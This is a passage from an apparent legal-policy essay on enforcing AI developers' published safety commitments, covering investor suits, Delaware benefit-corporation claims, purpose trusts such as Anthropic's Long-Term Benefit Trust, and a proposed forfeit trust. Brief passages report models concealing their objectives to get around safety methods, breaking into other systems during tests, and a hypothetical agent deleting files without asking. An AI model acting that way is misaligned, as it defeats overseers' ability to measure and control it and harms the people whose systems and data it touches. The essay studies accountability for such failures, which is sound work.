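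*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) falls between the two. Cigna, a health insurer, stressed the importance of obeying the law in its code of ethics. It also told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules and expected to keep spending heavily on compliance. In January 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of widespread failures to follow the program's rules.

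The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, called the code's statements a textbook example of puffery. The statements about compliance were more factual, but Cigna had made them tentatively, alongside warnings that the rules were complicated and changing. The court concluded that a reasonable investor would not have taken them as an assurance that Cigna was complying.

Signet then asked McMahon to throw out the claims based on its code. She refused in *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig.* (2019), finding that *Cigna* had not created a rule protecting everything in a code of conduct, according to Simpson Thacher (2019). Signet later settled for $240 million. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen cite the settlement to explain why lawyers kept bringing such cases after *Cigna*. But it also covered allegations about Signet's loans to customers, so its size is weak evidence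 of how much the claims based on the code were worth.

For AI developers in California, the HP decision matters most because it binds the federal courts there, unlike McMahon's rulings. It probably protects developers from investors' claims over most of a model specification, because so much of the text is aspirational.

The running example's sentence, "the agent will ask before any irreversible action," is closer to Signet's assurances. If the developer's shares traded publicly, investors could use the test results to show that the company knew the sentence was false. They would still have to show that the sentence mattered to the share price, which is plausible if the agent is the company's main product and unlikely if it is one of fifty products. Only people who bought shares during the ten days before the developer rewrote the sentence would have a straightforward claim.

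### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before first selling shares to the public. On November 18, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

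In the filing, Anthropic describes its legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which a court would almost certainly treat as puffery. The company describes its directors' duty more precisely, saying they must "balance" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes Anthropic as committed since its founding to prioritizing that benefit. A duty to balance is weaker than a duty to prioritize, so an investor could not call the filing false merely because the directors sometimes chose profit.

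Some commitments would be easier to test. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that Anthropic will embed outside evaluators in the company but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. If Anthropic told investors that evaluators had access to its systems after it had shut them out, the investors' claim would resemble the one against Signet. Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally gives investors no promise to enforce.

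Anthropic hedges heavily about how well its safety methods work. It warns that its models have become better at getting around some of these methods, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure the models' alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As in *Cigna*, such warnings make it hard for an investor to claim that the company promised success.

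A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that the risks it faced had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million.

Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior "could" result in "models operating outside of our intended controls", although its models had already broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged those incidents before it sold any shares, so investors would struggle to claim that the wording misled them. They would have a stronger claim if it had kept an incident secret. California's allegation that OpenAI did not disclose most of its losses of control would therefore matter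 to shareholders if OpenAI were a listed company.

Anthropic can also easily change its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It calls the policy "voluntary" on its website, and three new versions took effect in the ten weeks to July 8, 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment in its earlier form. Investors could sue if Anthropic falsely said it was following the current version, but they could hardly claim to have expected that version to last. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing each change, so secret weakening is less of a concern.

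People who bought in the offering have one stronger claim than HP's shareholders had. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material misstatements in its registration statement even if it made them honestly, and buyers usually do not have to prove they relied on the misstatement. The company can still argue that a statement was puffery. The law ties damages to the offering price, so while Anthropic's shares are worth more than $83, buyers generally have nothing to recover under Section 11.

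### What investors have sued over so far

Investors have sued AI companies mostly over products and money. On October 2, 2026, an Alphabet shareholder alleged that the company had misled investors about when its Gemini 3.5 Pro model would launch (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing*). Chief executive Sundar Pichai had said in May, "Give us until next month to get it to you." In June a pension fund sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had concealed problems with its Copilot products and the strain AI demand put on its cloud business (Levine, 2026, *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*).

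No prominent securities suit appears to concern a broken safety commitment. A skipped safety test is rarely easy to check and rarely moves a share price quickly, whereas a missed launch date is easy to check and can move the price within minutes. The nearest case is a suit over copyright and biometric data, which accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings that the company was misleading the public and training its models unlawfully, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

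When SpaceX went public, it adopted terms that prohibit class actions by investors and send disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers expect challenges to those terms. If the terms survive, most small shareholders will have losses too small to justify suing individually. Anthropic, a Delaware company, probably could not adopt the same terms, because Delaware amended its law in 2025 to keep at least one of the state's courts open to shareholders' claims.

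### Suing over a company's public purpose

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares, alone or together, sue its directors for failing to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The plaintiffs don't need to show that anyone made a false statement or that the share price fell.

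Going public greatly lowered this threshold for Anthropic. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, but since the listing a shareholder has needed only $2 million in stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. OpenAI is still private. At the $852 billion valuation investors gave it in March, 2% is worth about $17 billion, and only its nonprofit, Microsoft and a few other large investors could reach that alone. If OpenAI lists its shares, as it reportedly plans to, the $2 million threshold will apply to it as well.

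No Delaware court appears to have decided a claim that directors failed to strike this balance. Until recently few PBCs had listed shares, and someone who owns 2% of a private company can usually complain to the board directly. The legal test is also very easy to meet, because directors need only have had no conflict of interest, informed themselves, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Companies can also protect directors from paying damages for getting the balance wrong, which gives lawyers little financial incentive to sue.

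An Anthropic shareholder could use a departure from the Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that the directors had ignored the people a model might harm. The directors would win if their minutes showed that they had discussed the danger and had a defensible reason to go ahead. A hedge fund with $2 million of shares could use the same right to sue because it thought Anthropic spent too much on safety at the expense of profit.

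Shareholders with smaller holdings can still accuse directors of completely failing to oversee a critical danger. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders pursue that claim over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. The money went to Boeing because shareholders bring this kind of case on the company's behalf.

### How well investors' interests match the public's

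Investors are better equipped to sue than most other private enforcers. Pension funds can afford long cases, and specialist law firms will take strong cases for a share of the recovery. Shareholders with a proper purpose can also demand certain board records before they sue, a right that watchdog groups lack.

The problem with relying on investors is that they can benefit when a developer breaks its commitments. A developer that secretly skips a month of testing may launch before its rivals and become more valuable. Its shareholders lose money only if the truth comes out and the market reacts. If the company then pays damages, its current shareholders bear much of the cost, and the money goes to people who bought at the inflated price rather than to anyone the model has hurt.

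Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about risks to everyone else, but securities law mostly requires the company to disclose risks to investors.

Large pension and index funds have a broader interest, because they own shares in thousands of companies that an AI disaster could damage. Courts have given that interest little weight. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Meta's directors owed a duty to protect their shareholders' other investments. Unlike the directors of an ordinary corporation such as Meta, the directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people their company affects, but section 367 still leaves them wide discretion.

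Investors are therefore much better suited to punishing lies about safety than to making a company safe. Regulators could make better use of them by requiring each listed developer to state in its annual report whether it had followed its safety framework, and to list every exception. Executives already certify their companies' financial reports. A false statement about compliance would be too specific to excuse as an aspiration, and investors could sue over it if its exposure lowered the share price.

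## Enforcers named in advance: purpose trusts

Customers, donors and shareholders can enforce a commitment only if they happen to fit a legal rule written for another situation. A developer could instead choose an enforcer in advance by using a purpose trust, which holds property for a purpose rather than for identified people. Its trustees manage the property, and a trust enforcer can take them to court if they neglect the purpose. Anthropic already has a purpose trust, which elects most of its directors. But a trust binds only its trustees, so setting one up does not by itself commit a developer to anything about its models.

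### The old objection: nobody could sue

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees misuse the property. English judges long refused to uphold most trusts without beneficiaries, reasoning that trustees could do as they liked if nobody could sue them.

In the leading case, *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*, Ann Cracherode had left most of her estate to the bishop in trust for such "objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the court to declare the gift invalid, according to VanHofwegen's summary of the case. The attorney general could have enforced a gift to charity, but a liberal act need not be charitable. Sir William Grant held in 1804 that there must be "somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, and the family took the property. Later judges made a few exceptions,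 mostly for graves and pets.

*Re Astor* (1952) is closer to an AI developer's situation. In 1945 Viscount Astor's family put nearly all the shares of the company that owned *The Observer* into a trust. Its purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence and integrity of newspapers. Mr. Justice Roxburgh held the trust void because nobody could enforce it, and he was unwilling to allow large funds "which no court and no department of state can control". He also found the purposes too vague for a court to supervise. A trust "for the safe development of AI" would face both objections in England today.

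*Re Denley* (1969) narrowed the old rule. A company had given land to trustees in 1936 as a sports ground, mainly for its employees. Mr. Justice Goff upheld the trust, reasoning that the rule applied only to abstract or impersonal purposes. Here the employees benefited directly, a court could identify them, and they could sue if the trustees misused the ground.

A developer could use *Denley* to set up a trust that protects its paying customers, since it has a list of them, but not one that protects everyone an AI model might endanger. In 1986 an English court struck down a trust for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire because a class of about 2.5 million people was too large to be workable.

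### Statutes that create an enforcer

Some offshore jurisdictions and American states have since dealt with the objection through statutes that allow trusts without beneficiaries and give someone else the right to enforce them.

The Cayman Islands went furthest in 1997 with the STAR trust, named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, but only an enforcer can sue the trustees. Under the statute, quoted in Ogier's *The role of enforcer* (2023), even a person who receives money from the trust "does not, as such, have standing to enforce the trust". That person cannot obtain information about the trust either. In ordinary trust law, adult beneficiaries who all agree can often rewrite or end a trust, but the founder of a STAR trust can rule that out, according to Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*.

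The enforcer can be an individual or a company. The law presumes that an enforcer has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly in seeing that the trustees carry out the trust, though evidence of a contrary intention can displace this presumption (Carey Olsen, 2024). The deed that sets up the trust can make enforcement a duty or merely a right (Collas Crill, *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*). This difference matters considerably for a published commitment, because an enforcer with only a right can choose not to act.

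A Cayman enforcer can also have power over a company. In January 2024, the enforcer of a purpose trust asked the court to approve his plan to direct how the trustee used rights attached to the company's shares, according to Chambers' *STAR Trusts*. The Cayman court has confirmed that enforcers can seek its approval for momentous decisions on the same basis as trustees.

Bermuda lets more people enforce a purpose trust than Cayman does. Under its Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989, as amended in 1998, any enforcer named in the deed, the settlor (the person who created the trust), a trustee or anyone else with a "sufficient interest" can ask the court to enforce the trust. If none of them is able and willing, the attorney general can apply. A watchdog group might therefore get a hearing in Bermuda if the named enforcer did nothing, which it could not do in Cayman.

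Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code (UTC), a model law. Section 408 covers trusts for the care of animals, and section 409 covers other noncharitable purposes. Under both, the deed names the enforcer or a court appoints one. Section 408 gives animals more protection by letting anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer, which section 409 does not.

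Section 409 is also a poor fit for businesses. The model version limits a trust to 21 years, though Oregon allows 90, according to FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 130 § 130.190*. Delaware's separate statute on purpose trusts has no time limit. Section 409 also lets a court take away property the trust doesn't need for its purpose, which is awkward if the property is a growing company.

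Oregon created the stewardship trust in 2019 to hold businesses, because states that had only removed section 409's restrictions had not provided a framework for running such a trust (Oregon State Bar, 2025). A committee manages the trust alongside a trustee, and an enforcer supervises them. Nobody may hold two of these three roles, and the trust can last forever (OregonLaws, *ORS 130.193*). *Enrolled House Bill 2598* (Oregon Legislature, 2019) gives the enforcer the rights of a "qualified beneficiary", including the right to information from the trustee. A draft of the bill also required the committee to report to the enforcers at least once a year (Oregon Legislature).

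| Law | Who chooses the enforcer | What the enforcer may demand | If the office is vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman STAR trust | The settlor, someone the deed empowers, or the court | Trust accounts and documents, unless the deed limits this | The trustee must apply to the court |
| Bermuda | Whoever the deed empowers | Mainly what the deed provides | The settlor, a trustee or another interested person can sue, and failing them the attorney general |
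| UTC section 408 (animals) | The deed or the court, which can also remove an enforcer | A qualified beneficiary's information, such as annual reports | Anyone interested in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint someone |
| UTC section 409 (other purposes) | The deed or the court | The same as under section 408 | The court can appoint someone, but the section doesn't specify who may ask |
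| Delaware | The deed or the Court of Chancery | Mainly what the deed provides | The Court of Chancery can appoint someone |
| Oregon stewardship trust | Whoever the deed empowers | A qualified beneficiary's information and the committee's reports | The trustee or a committee member could ask a court to fill it |

These laws all entitle the enforcer to information about the trust, but not to an AI developer's test results, because the developer is not a trustee.

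### A trust does not bind the developer

Suppose the developer in the running example had put $100 million into a STAR trust whose stated purpose was to ensure that the developer's agent asks before any irreversible action. The agent then deletes the customer's files and the stranger's without asking. The enforcer could sue the trustees if they had wasted the money, but the trustees have done nothing wrong and never controlled the agent. The developer's failure to keep its published commitment is not a breach of the trust.

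The trustees need some power over the developer. The developer could sign a contract with them promising to follow its specification. They could then sue as parties to that contract, without having to show, as Wal-Mart's factory workers had to, that someone else's contract was meant to benefit them. Or the developer could give them an asset, such as voting shares or money that it gets back only if it follows the specification. Patagonia and Anthropic have both used shares.

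### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

In September 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, gave away the outdoor clothing company, then worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the stock. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights environmental damage, received the other 98%. The company expected to pay Holdfast about $100 million a year in profits it did not reinvest. Because the trust is not a charity, the family owed about $17.5 million in gift tax on the shares given to the trust.

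Patagonia says the trust exists to protect the company's purpose and values. The trust approves key decisions, including who sits on the board and any changes to the company's charter. A future chief executive who wanted to abandon the environmental mission would need the trust's cooperation, and no outside buyer can take control unless the trust gives it up.

Patagonia's own account is much vaguer about who supervises the trust. The Chouinard family guides it and chooses its leaders. The company does not appear to have published the deed, so an outsider cannot tell who could take the trustees to court. That may matter little while the founder's family cares about the mission, but the trust is meant to continue indefinitely after they are gone.

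Patagonia's customers gained no new rights. If the company broke a published promise about working conditions at its suppliers, the trustees could replace the directors, but they could also decide that the promise was not worth enforcing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They recently chose Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

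The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which have no economic value but let the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. In October, that meant four of seven directors. The company must also notify the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It would probably have to do so through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's stock market filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

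Few people can enforce the trust. The law professor John Morley and two coauthors wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company could, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes that passage and comments, "I don't know what this means." The thresholds were secret at the time. Anthropic publicly filed the trust agreement on October 26, 2026, among the exhibits listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A stockholder considering a claim today would need to rely on that agreement, not the 2023 description.

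Both groups that Morley described are odd choices to defend the public. The trustees are supposed to watch the company, and large stockholders usually sue to protect their investment. They would object much faster if the trustees neglected profit than if the trustees neglected safety. A customer, a watchdog group or someone Claude had harmed would have no claim under those terms. An attorney general could not easily use the powers that apply to charities either, because the trust must consider stockholders' financial interests as well as the interests of humanity.

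Even trustees eager to act would have little to enforce if Anthropic broke a published commitment. Their job is to help ensure that the company balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, and they have not undertaken to make Claude follow its constitution. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy had the board consult the trust before changing the policy, but did not give the trust a veto. If Anthropic had released the agent in the running example, the trustees could have removed the directors responsible, or they could reasonably have decided that one bad release did not justify removing them.

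The trustees have not always used their power. A director they had elected resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, short of a majority.

The trust is also easier to change than a perpetual one like Patagonia's. From the start, Anthropic included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power. These provisions are defensible because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise run the company badly indefinitely.

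In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic proposed to give a company owned by its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters just before completing the offering. It also proposed to authorize another class of stock, on completion, that would let employees vote on a few subjects. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right about the votes, the trust is a real check on outside investors but a weak one on Anthropic's leaders, who are the people most likely to decide whether to keep a safety commitment.

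Anthropic has also planned for the trust's disappearance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that if the Class T stock passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That would preserve the duty to balance, which stockholders have great difficulty enforcing.

### A trust that could make a broken commitment expensive

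A trust could do more for published commitments if it held money that the developer stood to lose. The following design uses the running example and illustrative figures. No developer is known to have set up anything like it.

1. **The fund.** The developer transfers $100 million to a professional trustee for ten years. The trustee invests it in government bonds at 4%, which yields $4 million a year. Half of that pays for the enforcer's office, and the developer receives the rest.

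2. **The promise.** In a contract with the trustee, the developer promises to keep a short list of commitments, each with a test. For "the agent will ask before any irreversible action," it promises not to release a version that fails to ask in more than 1% of an agreed set of cases.

3. **The audit.** The developer gives the enforcer the test results on the day its own managers receive them. The enforcer's engineers can repeat the tests on the version that the developer plans to release.

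4. **The forfeit.** If the enforcer alleges a breach, an independent arbitrator decides within 60 days and publishes the reasons. An accidental breach costs the developer $5 million, and another within three years costs $15 million. A knowing breach costs $30 million. A second knowing breach costs everything left in the fund.

5. **The payout.** People whom the breach harmed can claim their losses from the forfeited money. The remainder goes to charities named in the deed. The trustee and the enforcer get none of it.

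6. **Changes.** The developer must give 60 days' notice before it changes a listed commitment. If the enforcer objects and the arbitrator agrees that the change weakens the commitment, the developer must wait a year.

When the fund expires, the developer gets back whatever it has not forfeited.

The deed should state the trust's purpose as enforcing the listed commitments, in a named version, rather than promoting "safety" generally. Bermuda requires a purpose to be reasonably certain. A precise list is wise anywhere, because an arbitrator can decide whether a failure rate exceeds 1% far more easily than whether a company acted responsibly.

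In the running example, the managers and the enforcer would both have learned before the release that the agent failed in 8% of cases. Releasing it anyway would be a knowing breach and would cost the developer $30 million. If the customer spent $40,000 restoring files and the stranger spent $25,000, they would recover those sums and the charities would receive the remaining $29,935,000. The developer would owe the same amount even if the agent had deleted nothing, so the trust would also protect the other users who faced the 8% risk. Rewriting the sentence ten days later would not help the developer, because the old commitment would stay in force for at least 50 more days.

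The developer might argue that the forfeit is a penalty. English and American courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects, and $30 million looks large beside $65,000 of lost files. The trustee could answer that its interest covers every user, and that a wealthy company with good lawyers chose the figure. The trustee's case would be stronger if the contract treated the fund as money that the developer earns back through good behavior. But judges look at what a clause does as well as what it is called, so a court might still refuse to enforce the forfeit.

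### Whether the money would change anything

A forfeit works only if it costs more than the developer gains by breaking its word. Suppose releasing the agent a month early is worth $20 million. A $30 million forfeit would deter a developer that thinks only about money if the chance of being caught and losing is above two-thirds. That chance might be far lower without the audit, which lets the enforcer see the damaging results before anyone outside the company could. The main uncertainty is then what the arbitrator will decide.

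The amount also has to match the company's size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, it would earn $30 million in roughly four hours. A fund equal to 1% of annual revenue would be about $670 million, and forfeiting 30% of it would mean losing about $200 million. That would still be small for Anthropic, but a board would at least have to discuss it.

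The fund has a cost even if the developer never forfeits any of it. If the developer could earn 12% by investing $100 million in its own business, but receives only 2% from the trust, it gives up $10 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but a start-up that had raised $200 million could not sensibly lock up half of it, which is another reason to base the fund's size on revenue.

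A developer might still accept the cost to win cautious customers. A hospital choosing between two agents may prefer the one whose developer will lose money if the agent doesn't ask. The hospital also wouldn't have to worry whether the developer could pay, since the money would already be in the trust. Governments could ask for such a fund when they buy AI systems.

### Capture of the enforcer

The developer writes the deed, so it will be tempted to pick a friendly enforcer. A former executive or a consultant who hopes for more work would have an incentive to interpret the commitments generously. Even an independent person may become sympathetic after years of working closely with the developer's staff.

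The deed could reduce this danger by taking the choice of enforcer away from the developer. For example, a university, a consumer association and an engineering society could each choose one member of a panel that appoints the enforcer. The enforcer would serve a single five-year term, which only a court could end early, and could not work for the developer for three years afterwards. Oregon's rule that nobody may be both trustee and enforcer is also worth copying.

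The enforcer's $2 million budget should come automatically from the fund's income, because a developer that approved the budget every year could punish the enforcer by cutting it. The budget also should not rise when the developer forfeits money, because that would give the enforcer a reason to bring weak cases.

People hostile to the developer could also capture the enforcer. A competitor might fund one of the bodies that choose the panel, or an enforcer might use the audits to campaign against AI development. The arbitrator provides some protection, because an accusation alone brings no penalty. Strict confidentiality would be fair for test details that could help hackers, as long as the enforcer could still disclose that the developer had failed a test.

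### An enforcer who does nothing

Inaction may be a bigger danger than bias. An enforcer earns the same in a quiet year as in a difficult one, and bringing a case means accusing a powerful company of breaking its word. An article on Mondaq acknowledges criticism of the STAR enforcer's effectiveness but attributes it largely to a limited understanding of the role.

The Cayman rule makes a passive enforcer particularly hard to deal with, because nobody else can sue if the trustee ignores a breach. In 2024 a Cayman judge treated the rule as pivotal in deciding who could take part in a case about one family's trust, according to Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024). A settlor who used a STAR trust for this design should therefore name at least two enforcers and give both a duty to act, so that either can go to court if the other does not.

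The deed could also let anyone send the enforcer evidence of a breach, and give the enforcer 30 days to bring a case or publish its reasons for not doing so. If the enforcer missed the deadline, a backup enforcer, such as an established watchdog group, could bring the case and recover up to $500,000 of its costs from the fund. The Midas Project had no comparable right when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex.

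A backup enforcer would be less useful if it disagreed with the main enforcer's published decision not to act. If the backup could overrule every such decision, it would become the main enforcer, but if it had no power at all, the main enforcer could dismiss good complaints with a paragraph of explanation. A sensible compromise would let the backup take a rejected complaint to the arbitrator at its own expense and recover its costs only if it won. Some breaches would still go without a remedy, because a small nonprofit may not want to risk several hundred thousand dollars on a dispute over what one sentence means.

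## How the enforcers compare on the same broken commitment

The developer in the running example promised that "the agent will ask before any irreversible action", but released the agent knowing that it sometimes didn't. Ten days later, after the agent had deleted files belonging to a customer and a stranger, the developer rewrote the sentence. The table compares what each enforcer could do, under American law except in the row on Europe.

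| Enforcer | Can they sue? | What must they prove? | Can they get the test results before suing? | What can they win? | Does the rewrite defeat them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general, under SB 53 | Only if the sentence is also in the safety framework | The developer did not follow its framework | Yes, by subpoena | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| State attorney general, under consumer law | Yes | The sentence was likely to mislead | Yes, by subpoena | In California, up to $2,500 per violation, repayment and an order | No |
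| FTC | Yes | The sentence was likely to mislead, and mattered to customers | Yes, by formal demand | Usually an order, seldom money | No, but it leaves little to stop |
| Advocacy group in California | Probably not | A loss of its own, and reliance on the sentence | No | An order | It weakens the request |
| Consumer association in Europe | Yes, if the developer sells to consumers | The sentence was likely to mislead (Dutch law makes the developer prove its claim true) | Rarely | A declaration, an order or compensation | A court may refuse an order |
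| Charity regulator | Only if a charity controls the developer | Directors neglected their duties or put profit first | Yes | An order to the charity | No |
| Donor | Only if the gift required the agent to ask | The developer broke that condition | No | An order protecting the gift | Not if the gift agreement fixed the wording |
| Customer who lost files | Yes | The sentence was part of the deal, or the customer relied on it | No | Compensation, perhaps capped at a year's fees | No |
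| Stranger, as third-party beneficiary | Only if the contract grants the right | The developer broke the contract | No | Whatever the contract provides | Depends on the contract |
| Stranger, as an injured person | Yes, in negligence | A duty, carelessness, and that lost data is property damage | No | Compensation | No |
| Investor | Only if the shares are listed and the investor bought during the ten days | The developer knew the sentence was false, and the price fell when the truth came out | No | Damages | No, but later buyers have no claim |
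| Trust enforcer | Only if the developer signed a contract with the trust | The failure rate exceeded the agreed limit | Yes, if the contract says so | The agreed forfeit | Not during the notice period |

Rewriting the commitment later gives the developer little protection against most claims, because they concern what it told people at the time. The edit does hurt anyone seeking an order about future conduct, because a judge may see nothing left to stop. Advocacy groups and European consumer associations mainly seek such orders, and they are among the few private enforcers that can act before anybody loses files.

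The test results matter more than the rewrite. Without them, the customer can prove only one deletion, which the developer can describe as a rare accident. Officials can demand the results before suing, but a customer or an investor usually has to allege, without having seen the developer's records, that the developer knew about the problem.

The remedies also differ in size. If releasing the agent early was worth $20 million, one SB 53 penalty would equal at most 5% of that gain. Under California's consumer law, the attorney general could win penalties matching the gain only if the court counted at least 8,000 violations, for example one for each customer who saw the sentence. The customer who lost files might recover a few thousand dollars.

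Small changes to the facts would remove several enforcers. If the agent had deleted nothing, the stranger would have no claim, but officials, a European association and a trust enforcer could still act, as could a Californian who had bought the agent because of the sentence. If the developer had originally written that the agent "should" ask, almost every claim in the table would be weaker, and the developer would be better protected than if it rewrote the sentence afterwards.

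### Whether enforcement makes developers promise less

People who oppose wider standing expect lawyers to remove any commitment firm enough to sue over. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, similarly warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that pressure to show that models follow their specifications could lead developers to describe behaviors vaguely or leave out the difficult ones. He is writing about published evidence, but lawsuits would add financial risk to the same pressure.

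Developers might also become less candid. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the old version. For example, it had finished some tests three days late and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody could fine it for these lapses. If each one might have cost it $1 million, its lawyers would probably have advised against publishing the list.

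A firm promise can distort a company's judgment too. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding such capabilities could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. A legal penalty would have increased that pressure.

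These are good reasons to expect some chilling effect, but the dates of the main revisions mostly suggest other causes. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before California's legislature passed SB 53. It had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. The exception for critical-risk models is still a response to competition, because it depends on what rivals release.

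Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 27 months before SB 53 took effect and five in the six months or so after, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The faster pace makes its revisions look more like a reaction to the law, but several of the later changes were clarifications, and one added a check by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic had also weakened a safeguard earlier, without any legal pressure, when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude some threats from insiders. It first applied the standard to a model that same month.

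The important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Anthropic said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. According to Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. That explanation suits Anthropic because it puts part of the blame on others. Still, Anthropic had already moved its SB 53 duties into a separate compliance document, so the main policy carried much less legal risk by then.

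Those compliance documents are the best evidence that law changes what developers write. Anthropic and OpenAI each produced a second document for regulators and kept the fuller one voluntary. But law also seems to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had dropped. In April 2025 the company stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's code of practice, included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

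OpenAI's motive for revising the Model Spec in October 2026 is harder to determine. The revision reorganized the document around five broad values and removed much of the detailed style guidance. By then, Adam Raine's parents and Florida's attorney general had both cited the Spec in court, which gave OpenAI's lawyers a reason to prefer broad values to precise rules. OpenAI said it made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

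The text mostly supports OpenAI. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that they were similar in practice and that the new one was still built from rules. The deleted material included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which were unlikely to lead to lawsuits. OpenAI also added some firm rules, such as one against evading a restriction by delegating the task. The change most likely to help OpenAI in a case like the running example is that the rule on side effects is now easier to override.

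So far, competition seems to have weakened the promises, while law has mainly changed which document contains the binding ones. Having fewer promises is not always worse. Williams and Freund would rather companies were honest about their constraints than keep publishing commitments they won't follow, though they worry that others will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse.

From January 2027, researchers could test whether enforcement discourages promises, because New York's and Illinois's laws bind developers to their safety frameworks but not to their model specifications. They could count the firm, checkable sentences in successive versions of both. If it does, frameworks should lose such sentences faster than specifications, and large developers should cut more of them than companies too small for these laws to cover. The count would have to include the fuller voluntary policies as well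 as the compliance documents.

### Who would know about a breach

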